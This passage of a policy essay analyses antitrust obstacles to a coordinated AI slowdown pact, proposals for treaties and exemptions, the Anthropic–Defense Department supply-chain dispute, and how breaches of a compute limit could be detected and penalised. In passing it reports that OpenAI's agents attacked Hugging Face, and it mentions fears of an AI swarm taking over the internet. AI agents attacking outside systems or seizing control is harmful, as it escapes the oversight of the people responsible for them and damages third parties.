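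The complaint, which contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses, describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The plaintiffs also treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. If that argument succeeds, other companies will have a reason not to ask publicly whether their plans are lawful.

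The plaintiffs may have trouble showing what the companies agreed to do. An executive can agree that the industry should slow down without promising to slow his own company, and Altman's reply welcomed federal safety requirements rather than a pact. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a complaint against telephone companies whose similar behaviour could have come from each acting alone. The AI plaintiffs have more evidence, including a public invitation, favourable replies and Lehane's confirmation of joint work, but nobody has shown that the joint work included a limit on anyone's models.

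The plaintiffs would also have to prove a loss, which means estimating how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement. METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before would not help them, though they could reply that progress would have been even faster without the agreement. As far as anyone has shown, Anthropic's training delay in November was its own decision, so it would normally raise little concern under Section 1. The plaintiffs may still cite it as a sign that the companies were carrying out their agreement.

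Levine (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that in early October the case was still at the complaint stage and no judge had certified a class, the step that would let the four plaintiffs represent other subscribers.

### The request for an exemption

Amodei had asked publicly for a narrow waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The "moat" in the title is a business term for anything that keeps competitors away from an established company.

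Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had already said on 15 September that companies asking for regulation were "asking for barriers to entry", and that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" when those companies also wanted an antitrust exemption. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

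Other members of Congress had been more receptive. On 23 July, one senator and one representative from each party introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had also tried to add an antitrust exemption to defence legislation.

The July bill would protect companies that share information, help one another or coordinate delays to deal with six kinds of risk. These include weapons of mass destruction, serious threats to critical infrastructure, and a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee AI or turn it off. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors advised the bill's sponsors, describes several safeguards. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay. A company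 that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to address a listed risk. The department could ask a court to stop a well-meant delay that was likely to make the risk worse.

The requirement that safety be the only purpose is strict, which makes the bill harder to abuse. But a developer that pauses also saves money on computing, and a plaintiff would search its emails for mentions of the savings as evidence of a second purpose, so cautious lawyers might still advise against a pause.

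Supporters can point to discussions that companies say they have avoided. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its director, Chris Meserole, testified about distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. He said members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect it and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". This is fairly direct evidence that antitrust worries are preventing some discussions. But distillation also takes business from Forum members, so cooperation against it would protect their profits as well as national security.

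Opponents answer that the law already allows most useful cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models without an exemption. Felstead, who wants clearer protection for developers, agrees that joint testing and sharing incident reports would probably survive a challenge. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues that developers can do more joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

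The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts surveyed by a business lobby group in November opposed an antitrust exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One respondent warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that harm competition. In 1980, for instance, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire safety association's meeting with 230 recruits, who helped defeat a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The Supreme Court later held that antitrust law applied to the manufacturers' actions.

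These critics are right about joint testing, but their argument offers little support for a joint pause, which competition law is most likely to prohibit. Others fear that an exemption would entrench the largest firms, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one "a ruse". The leading developers could use permission to talk about safety to compare release dates, or to write standards that only a company with a large compliance department could meet.

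If every developer had to pause, the leading companies would keep their lead, but if the pause covered only models above a dangerous level of capability, smaller competitors could catch up until they reached that level too. An exemption from competition law limited to the second kind of pause would be harder to criticize as a way to protect the leaders from competition, although they would still have an interest in where the threshold was set.

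### Lawful ways to coordinate

| Route | Who has to act | Could it cover a joint pause? | Protection from customers' lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law that orders a pause | Congress | Yes | Full, for doing what the law requires |
| The July 2026 bill | Congress | Yes, for the listed risks | A defence that the company has to prove |
| Agency guidance | The Justice Department and the FTC | Perhaps | None |
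| A standards body | The companies | Probably not | Little for the companies taking part |
| An agreement under the Defense Production Act | The president and the attorney general | Possibly | A defence for actions within the agreement |

A law that orders a pause avoids the competition law problem because companies that obey it are not conspiring. Congress could pass such a law to carry out a treaty, and the developers would then not need to promise one another anything. But the government has to order the pause, not just approve of it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies said that federal officials had known and approved of their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this would not have protected them, since Congress had not given the officials the power to grant immunity.

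The White House accord gives its signatories no immunity from competition law. Most of it should carry little legal risk, because each company promises to control its own models. The companies have also agreed to develop common standards, and the risk would grow if they used those standards to decide when all of them could release a model. A competition lawyer could sit in on the talks about standards, as one did for the nuclear reactor vendors.

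Agency guidance could come sooner than a law. Guidelines from 2000 explained how the two federal agencies judged cooperation between competitors, but the agencies withdrew them in December 2024. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, according to *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026). By June 2026 the agencies had opened a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines, and several organisations, including the research group RAND, had asked for guidance on AI. The agencies do not appear to have issued any yet. A company can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a particular plan, called a "business review", but the answer may take months.

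Developers would know from guidance when the federal agencies were likely to sue, but it would not bind state attorneys general or customers like those who sued in September. The agencies said in 2014 that companies could share information about cyberattacks, and Congress still passed an exemption for such sharing in 2015.

Companies can set up a joint research venture or work through a standards body without waiting for approval. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the agencies risk paying only actual damages instead of triple damages. The law covers joint safety tests but excludes agreements that restrict the sale of the companies' own products. Standards bodies get similar protection, but it does not extend to the companies on their committees. A standards body could define a good test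 for dangerous capabilities, but if its members also agreed to stop work whenever a model failed, their agreement would raise the same legal questions as any other agreement to pause.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers a stronger option. The president can bring competitors together to make a "voluntary agreement" if conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. The law defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. A government official chairs the drafting meetings, which are fully transcribed. Before the agreement takes effect, the attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve its purpose. Companies that stay within its terms then have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims. The agreement lasts up to five years and is renewable.

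The government used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate their pandemic response. The suppliers were trying to get more masks and medicines to hospitals, whereas AI developers would be agreeing to supply less, and someone would probably challenge that use in court. The president would also have to want to use the power. Trump dismissed the September calls for regulation as part of a "conspiracy", though he hosted the signing of the accord two weeks later.

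### The same pact in Europe

An American exemption would not protect developers in the European Union, where Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly covers agreements that "limit or control" technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel. A safety pact would have a better purpose, and Article 101 does allow some agreements that bring progress, as long as consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable and real competition remains. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, a benefit to society can count if the customers are largely among those who gain, so EU law suits a pact against catastrophe better than American law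 does. But the companies would have to judge for themselves whether they met the conditions, and if they were wrong they could be fined up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover.

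## Should AI developers be direct parties, and in what form?

If governments agreed on a limit to AI training and wrote it into national law, developers could obey it without breaking competition law, and nobody would need their signatures. Their signatures may still be useful, because a developer that became a direct party would have to answer for a breach even if its own government was slow to act or inclined to protect it.

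### What a developer's signature would add

Developers hold most of the evidence about whether they are complying. They also control the machines, so they can start complying the same day.

Regulators can already get that evidence from developers that have signed nothing; the European Commission, for example, can demand documents from them. Making developers direct parties would matter more when foreign governments need the evidence. Under national implementation, those governments learn only what the developer's home government passes on, whereas a direct party could be required to report straight to the international body, as nuclear operators in the EU do.

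Companies can also move faster than states. Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators and had begun to do so by the following month, while governments have been discussing international rules for private security companies since 2010. But Anthropic also dropped its earlier promise to pause, which it could do without anyone else's consent. Other parties could rely on a developer more if it had to give a year or two's notice before withdrawing, because they would have time to adjust their plans.

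A single signature could also cover a company's work in several countries. A developer might train a model in Texas, rent more chips in the Gulf and employ researchers in London. A treaty normally applies only to the territory of the states that joined it, so it might not cover all of that work. But a company's signature binds only the legal entity that signs. The Metals Company's subsidiaries held the seabed contracts, and another subsidiary applied to the US government for a rival permit. An AI agreement would have to cover the parent company, everything it controls and any computing it rents.

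### The objections

When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth broke with Anthropic in February 2026, he wrote that "unelected tech executives" would not decide the fate of the armed forces. The same complaint applies to treaties, since voters can remove a government that signs a bad agreement but not a chief executive. Supporters of direct status can answer that developers could be parties without writing the rules. States could write them and offer them to developers as a standard contract, much as the International Seabed Authority does with mining companies. That resolves the complaint for the original text, but the problem returns when states want to tighten the limit. Requiring developers' consent to changes would give each of them a veto, but without that requirement they have little reason to sign an agreement that others can rewrite.

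Critics of company-led schemes worry more about who writes the rules. Meta's chief executive drafted the White House accord, and critics such as Hanley and Rao also distrust the request for an antitrust exemption. One answer is that companies influence rules anyway, and a formal role makes that influence visible and lets others limit it. Security companies, for instance, are a minority on the board that oversees their code. This works reasonably well for armed guards, because a foreign ministry official can judge whether a rule on the use of force makes sense. Far fewer people outside AI developers can judge a claim that a safety test is impractical, so a board could still depend on the companies for its facts even if it could outvote them.

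Governments might also use a company's signature to avoid blame. If a developer is held responsible for its own breach, its government can say that the matter is closed. A treaty could prevent this by keeping the state responsible for supervising the company, as sponsoring states are in seabed mining. But the governments that write treaties tend to be careful about their own liability. For example, the members of Intelsat, the satellite system, specified that a state did not guarantee the conduct of the company it had chosen as a signatory.

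A developer that disliked the rules could move to another country. This would be harder than moving most software companies, since large data centres take years to build and only a few factories make the best chips. Governments could stop those factories from supplying a company that had fled. Model weights and researchers are much easier to move, though. Developers also change owners. An agreement could require any buyer to take on the seller's obligations, but that would not help if a government took over a developer in an emergency, because the government would not have agreed to the promise the developer made to the international body.

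The hardest objection to answer is that some developers may never sign. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would probably gain a couple of years if they did not enforce it elsewhere. Supporters can reply that very few companies train the largest models, and that others could join as they approach the limit. Chinese developers also have some experience of signing commitments. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set written by a Chinese industry alliance.

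This reply doesn't deal with open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. A developer can promise not to publish the weights of its next model, but it can't recall weights it has already published. A limit on very large training runs would also miss some capable open models. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek's R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴, both far below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law.

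### A treaty with no seat for companies

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. They drafted an agreement between states that would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until somebody knew how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, which runs it.

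The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are unrestricted. States would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide. Police and intelligence agencies would find existing chips and bring them under monitoring, and export controls would keep new ones in the system. Against countries that refused to cooperate, the coalition could use sanctions and visa bans and, if necessary, disrupt a dangerous project.

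Companies appear in this plan mainly as owners of chips, and their employees as people to interview. The plan's low limits on computation are one reason to think this role is right. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 1,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in 29 days. A limit at that level would cover many start-ups and some universities, and states could hardly sign an agreement with each of them. A limit of 10²⁶ would cover far fewer organizations, so it would be practical to make them direct parties.

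Scher and colleagues accept that the plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead and risk exposing secrets during inspections. They say the political will for it doesn't exist yet. They want few parties to have a say in changing the agreement so that it can keep up with the technology, and the same reasoning counts against giving developers a vote. But the small council has a serious weakness, because if an American developer cheated with its government's help, the accused government would hold one of the two original seats.

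### Amodei's plan and China's answer

Amodei's September plan gives companies a large role at first and a smaller one later. Developers in democratic countries would admit evaluators and would also agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law requires it. Governments would negotiate the global step with one another. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and that the steps need not happen strictly in order. He wanted to act now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

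Amodei ranked possible global agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Governments would find it harder to agree on testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest agreement would set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Amodei compared this to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers and left each side its deterrent. The comparison makes the proposal look a little more workable than it is, because satellites could count missile silos, but there is no agreed way to measure how fast a model is improving itself.

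On 6 December Amodei added the condition that the American industry should not pause unless the pause was global and included China, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He thought the chances of such a pause were "very low", but that it was worth trying for because it could give safety researchers an extra year or two. He thought it more realistic that democracies would slow themselves down while limiting China's progress with security measures and export controls, and that the Chinese Communist Party would hold back its own developers because powerful AI threatened its rule. The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) quotes him as insisting that a global pause be verifiable and doubting that it would last.

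The condition is reasonable, but it also lets Anthropic support a global pause without expecting to have to carry one out. Amodei thinks another outcome is more likely, and that outcome relies on export controls that China regards as hostile, which could make Chinese officials less willing to discuss a joint pause.

China wants governments to negotiate. Asked about Amodei's remarks on 8 December, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called for "genuine multilateralism" and a global framework based on broad consensus, The News International reported. She made no commitment on a pause, and her answer was consistent with earlier Chinese proposals. In October 2023 China supported talks under the United Nations on an international institution for AI, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Companies could contribute to such a body, but states would be its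 members. A framework that needs broad consensus would also be very different from a council led by Washington and Beijing.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed without companies

Nevertheless, at a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and to a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that the threshold for using the channel and the information each side would share were unclear. The next dialogue was due in November, and the two armed forces were to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

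Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. This goes further than the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is hard to tell how much further. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent refers to "any military decisions" and, a moment later, to "major" military actions. A drone that picks its own target might violate a rule covering any military decision but be allowed under one limited to major actions.

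Neither government announced any way to check compliance with the military understanding or any penalty for breaking it. Still, governments command the armed forces, so they could make promises on this subject without consulting a company.

The incident channel is different because governments may not know that an incident has happened. In July, OpenAI's computers held the record of what its agents had done to Hugging Face. If the target had been a Chinese company, American officials could have told Beijing only what OpenAI had told them. The channel therefore depends on developers reporting incidents quickly to their governments, as California's law partly requires. National law could require this without making any developer a party to the agreement.

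### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A dispute over military use shows some of what could happen if a developer became a party and its government later wanted it to break its promise. The facts come mostly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the department asked for a new term allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that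 AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human control.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said he would otherwise declare it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed in early March.

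Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair process. She noted that on 4 March, after the designation, an under-secretary had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". In April, federal agencies had also begun working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. She found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, sided with the government, arguing that Lin had underestimated the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

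The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government on 25 September, so the department could keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority applied a broader 2018 law that covers the risk of someone "manipulating" a product so that it fails to work. It accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that motive was irrelevant (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*). Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deception and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

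The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that the company argues the ruling exposes others to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

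So far, Anthropic has kept its promise. It declined to sell on terms it objected to, accepted heavy losses and won one of its two cases. This is better evidence of a company's resolve than any pledge signed at a summit.

But the promise may have prevented very little. Anthropic could neither see how the department used Claude nor stop a forbidden use. Even the judge who ruled for Anthropic said that the department was free to choose another supplier. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The government can get around one company's refusal by buying from a competitor, unless the competitors have made the same promise.

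A treaty promise could put a developer in a worse position. Anthropic was legally free to turn down a contract, but if it had promised to admit foreign inspectors and Washington had forbidden the visit on security grounds, it would have had to break either the agreement or the law. Under the appeals court's reading of "manipulate", the department might also use the 2018 law against a developer that trained its model to refuse certain military tasks because of an international commitment. Chinese developers would be even less able to resist their government, since a 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work.

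### One breach under five designs

Suppose an agreement limits any training run to 10²⁶ operations. At the speed assumed earlier, an American developer with 100,000 chips could reach the limit in 29 days. It trains for 58 days and records the last 29 as time spent answering customers' questions. The finished model has used 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and some of the company's engineers know that its records for about 69 million chip-hours are false.

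What happens next depends on who made the agreement.

| Design | Who signs | Who detects the breach | Who may accuse | Who decides | What penalty follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States only, with national law | States | A national regulator, treaty inspectors or a foreign intelligence service | US officials accuse the developer. Other states accuse the United States | A US court for the developer, a council of states for the United States | A fine or prosecution at home, and possibly sanctions on the state |
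| Two-level agreement | States sign a treaty, and developers a second agreement | Inspectors, with help from other signatories | States, the inspectorate and rival developers | A governing board, then arbitrators | A fine, suspension or expulsion, after which the home state must act |
| Separate certified code | Developers | An auditor whom the developer pays, or a whistleblower | Anyone who complains to the association behind the code | The association's board | Loss of the certificate, and perhaps of customers |
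| Contract with an international agency | States sign a treaty, and developers sign contracts | The agency's inspectors | The agency | The agency, with an appeal to a tribunal | A fine, or loss of whatever the agency provides |
| Pact among companies | Developers | Rivals or a shared auditor | The other developers | An arbitrator or court, if the pact is lawful | Damages, and the others may stop complying |

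**States only.** An engineer who reports the false records to an American regulator could end the case quickly, because a court can fine the company and order it to stop using the model. If the regulator does nothing, China might learn of the run from its spies, but it would have a claim only against the United States, for failing to supervise the company. To pursue that claim, China would have to reveal some of what it knew and then persuade a council on which the United States sat. Most governments would hesitate to impose sanctions on the United States over one company's training run.

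Under a **two-level agreement**, rival developers could bring the case themselves, and they have a strong motive to. They might learn of a breach from an engineer who changed jobs, or notice that the new model was better than a permitted training run should produce. They could also make false accusations to slow a competitor down, so the inspectorate would have to screen complaints. If the inspectorate found a breach, the developer could appeal to arbitrators, as Intelsat's signatories could, but it would need to suspend use of the model during the appeal. Otherwise, the developer could gain more from the delay than from winning.

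Expulsion would hurt a developer only if membership brought something valuable, such as the right to buy advanced chips or sell in other members' markets. The treaty could require the United States either to put an expelled developer under equally strict national rules or to withdraw from the agreement. The main attraction of this design is that it keeps both the government and the company responsible. A government that secretly wanted the model could still protect its developer, as it could under a treaty between states alone, and the only difference is that it would have to answer to more people.

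Under a certified code, an auditor on a yearly visit would arrive after the training run had finished, but could still find false records through careful sampling. However, the developer would choose the auditor, and the association could do no more than expel the company and tell its customers. Government purchasing made the security firms' code effective and might do the same here. But in the dispute over Claude, the Defense Department used its buying power against a supplier for keeping a restriction, so it might well overlook a breach that had produced a better model.

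A developer could sign a contract with an AI agency. The agency's inspectors could then open a case without any state making an accusation, which would remove much of the diplomatic risk. The developer would have agreed to let them in when it signed. However, the International Seabed Authority can offer companies rights to seabed minerals because its members recognise it as the only body that can grant them. An AI agency would have nothing comparable to offer unless states gave it control over something developers needed, probably chips. Even then, the United States could offer its own developers another supply, much as it offered The Metals Company another permit.

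**A pact among companies.** Developers could set this up soonest, but it would be the easiest to challenge. If the others demanded damages from a developer they accused of breaking the pact, it could argue that the pact had been an illegal restraint of trade from the start. Customers could then bring claims against all the developers, including those that had complied. In practice, the penalty for breaking the pact is that the others would resume training. This might deter a developer that values the pause, but one that never wanted it would lose nothing when the pact collapsed.

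### How large the penalty would have to be

A fine deters a developer only if cheating costs more, on average, than it earns. Suppose the developer keeps the forbidden model even when inspectors catch it:

smallest effective fine = value of the model ÷ chance of being caught and punished

If a model is worth $2 billion to a developer and the chance of being fined for a violation is one in four, the fine must exceed $8 billion to deter the violation. If the chance is one in two, the fine must exceed $4 billion. California's maximum fine is far too low to do this, and even the EU's could be too low for a very valuable model.

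Now suppose the developer has to give up the model when inspectors catch it, before earning anything from it:

smallest effective fine = value of the model × (1 − chance) ÷ chance

The fine then falls to $6 billion if the chance of detection is one in four, and to $2 billion if it is one in two. Better detection and the power to take the model away therefore lower the fine more together than either does alone. Under a treaty between states, a national court could order the developer to delete the model. An international board or agency could do so only if the agreement gave it that power, and an industry association would probably have to ask the developer to do it. In every case, somebody would have to check that the developer had not kept a copy.
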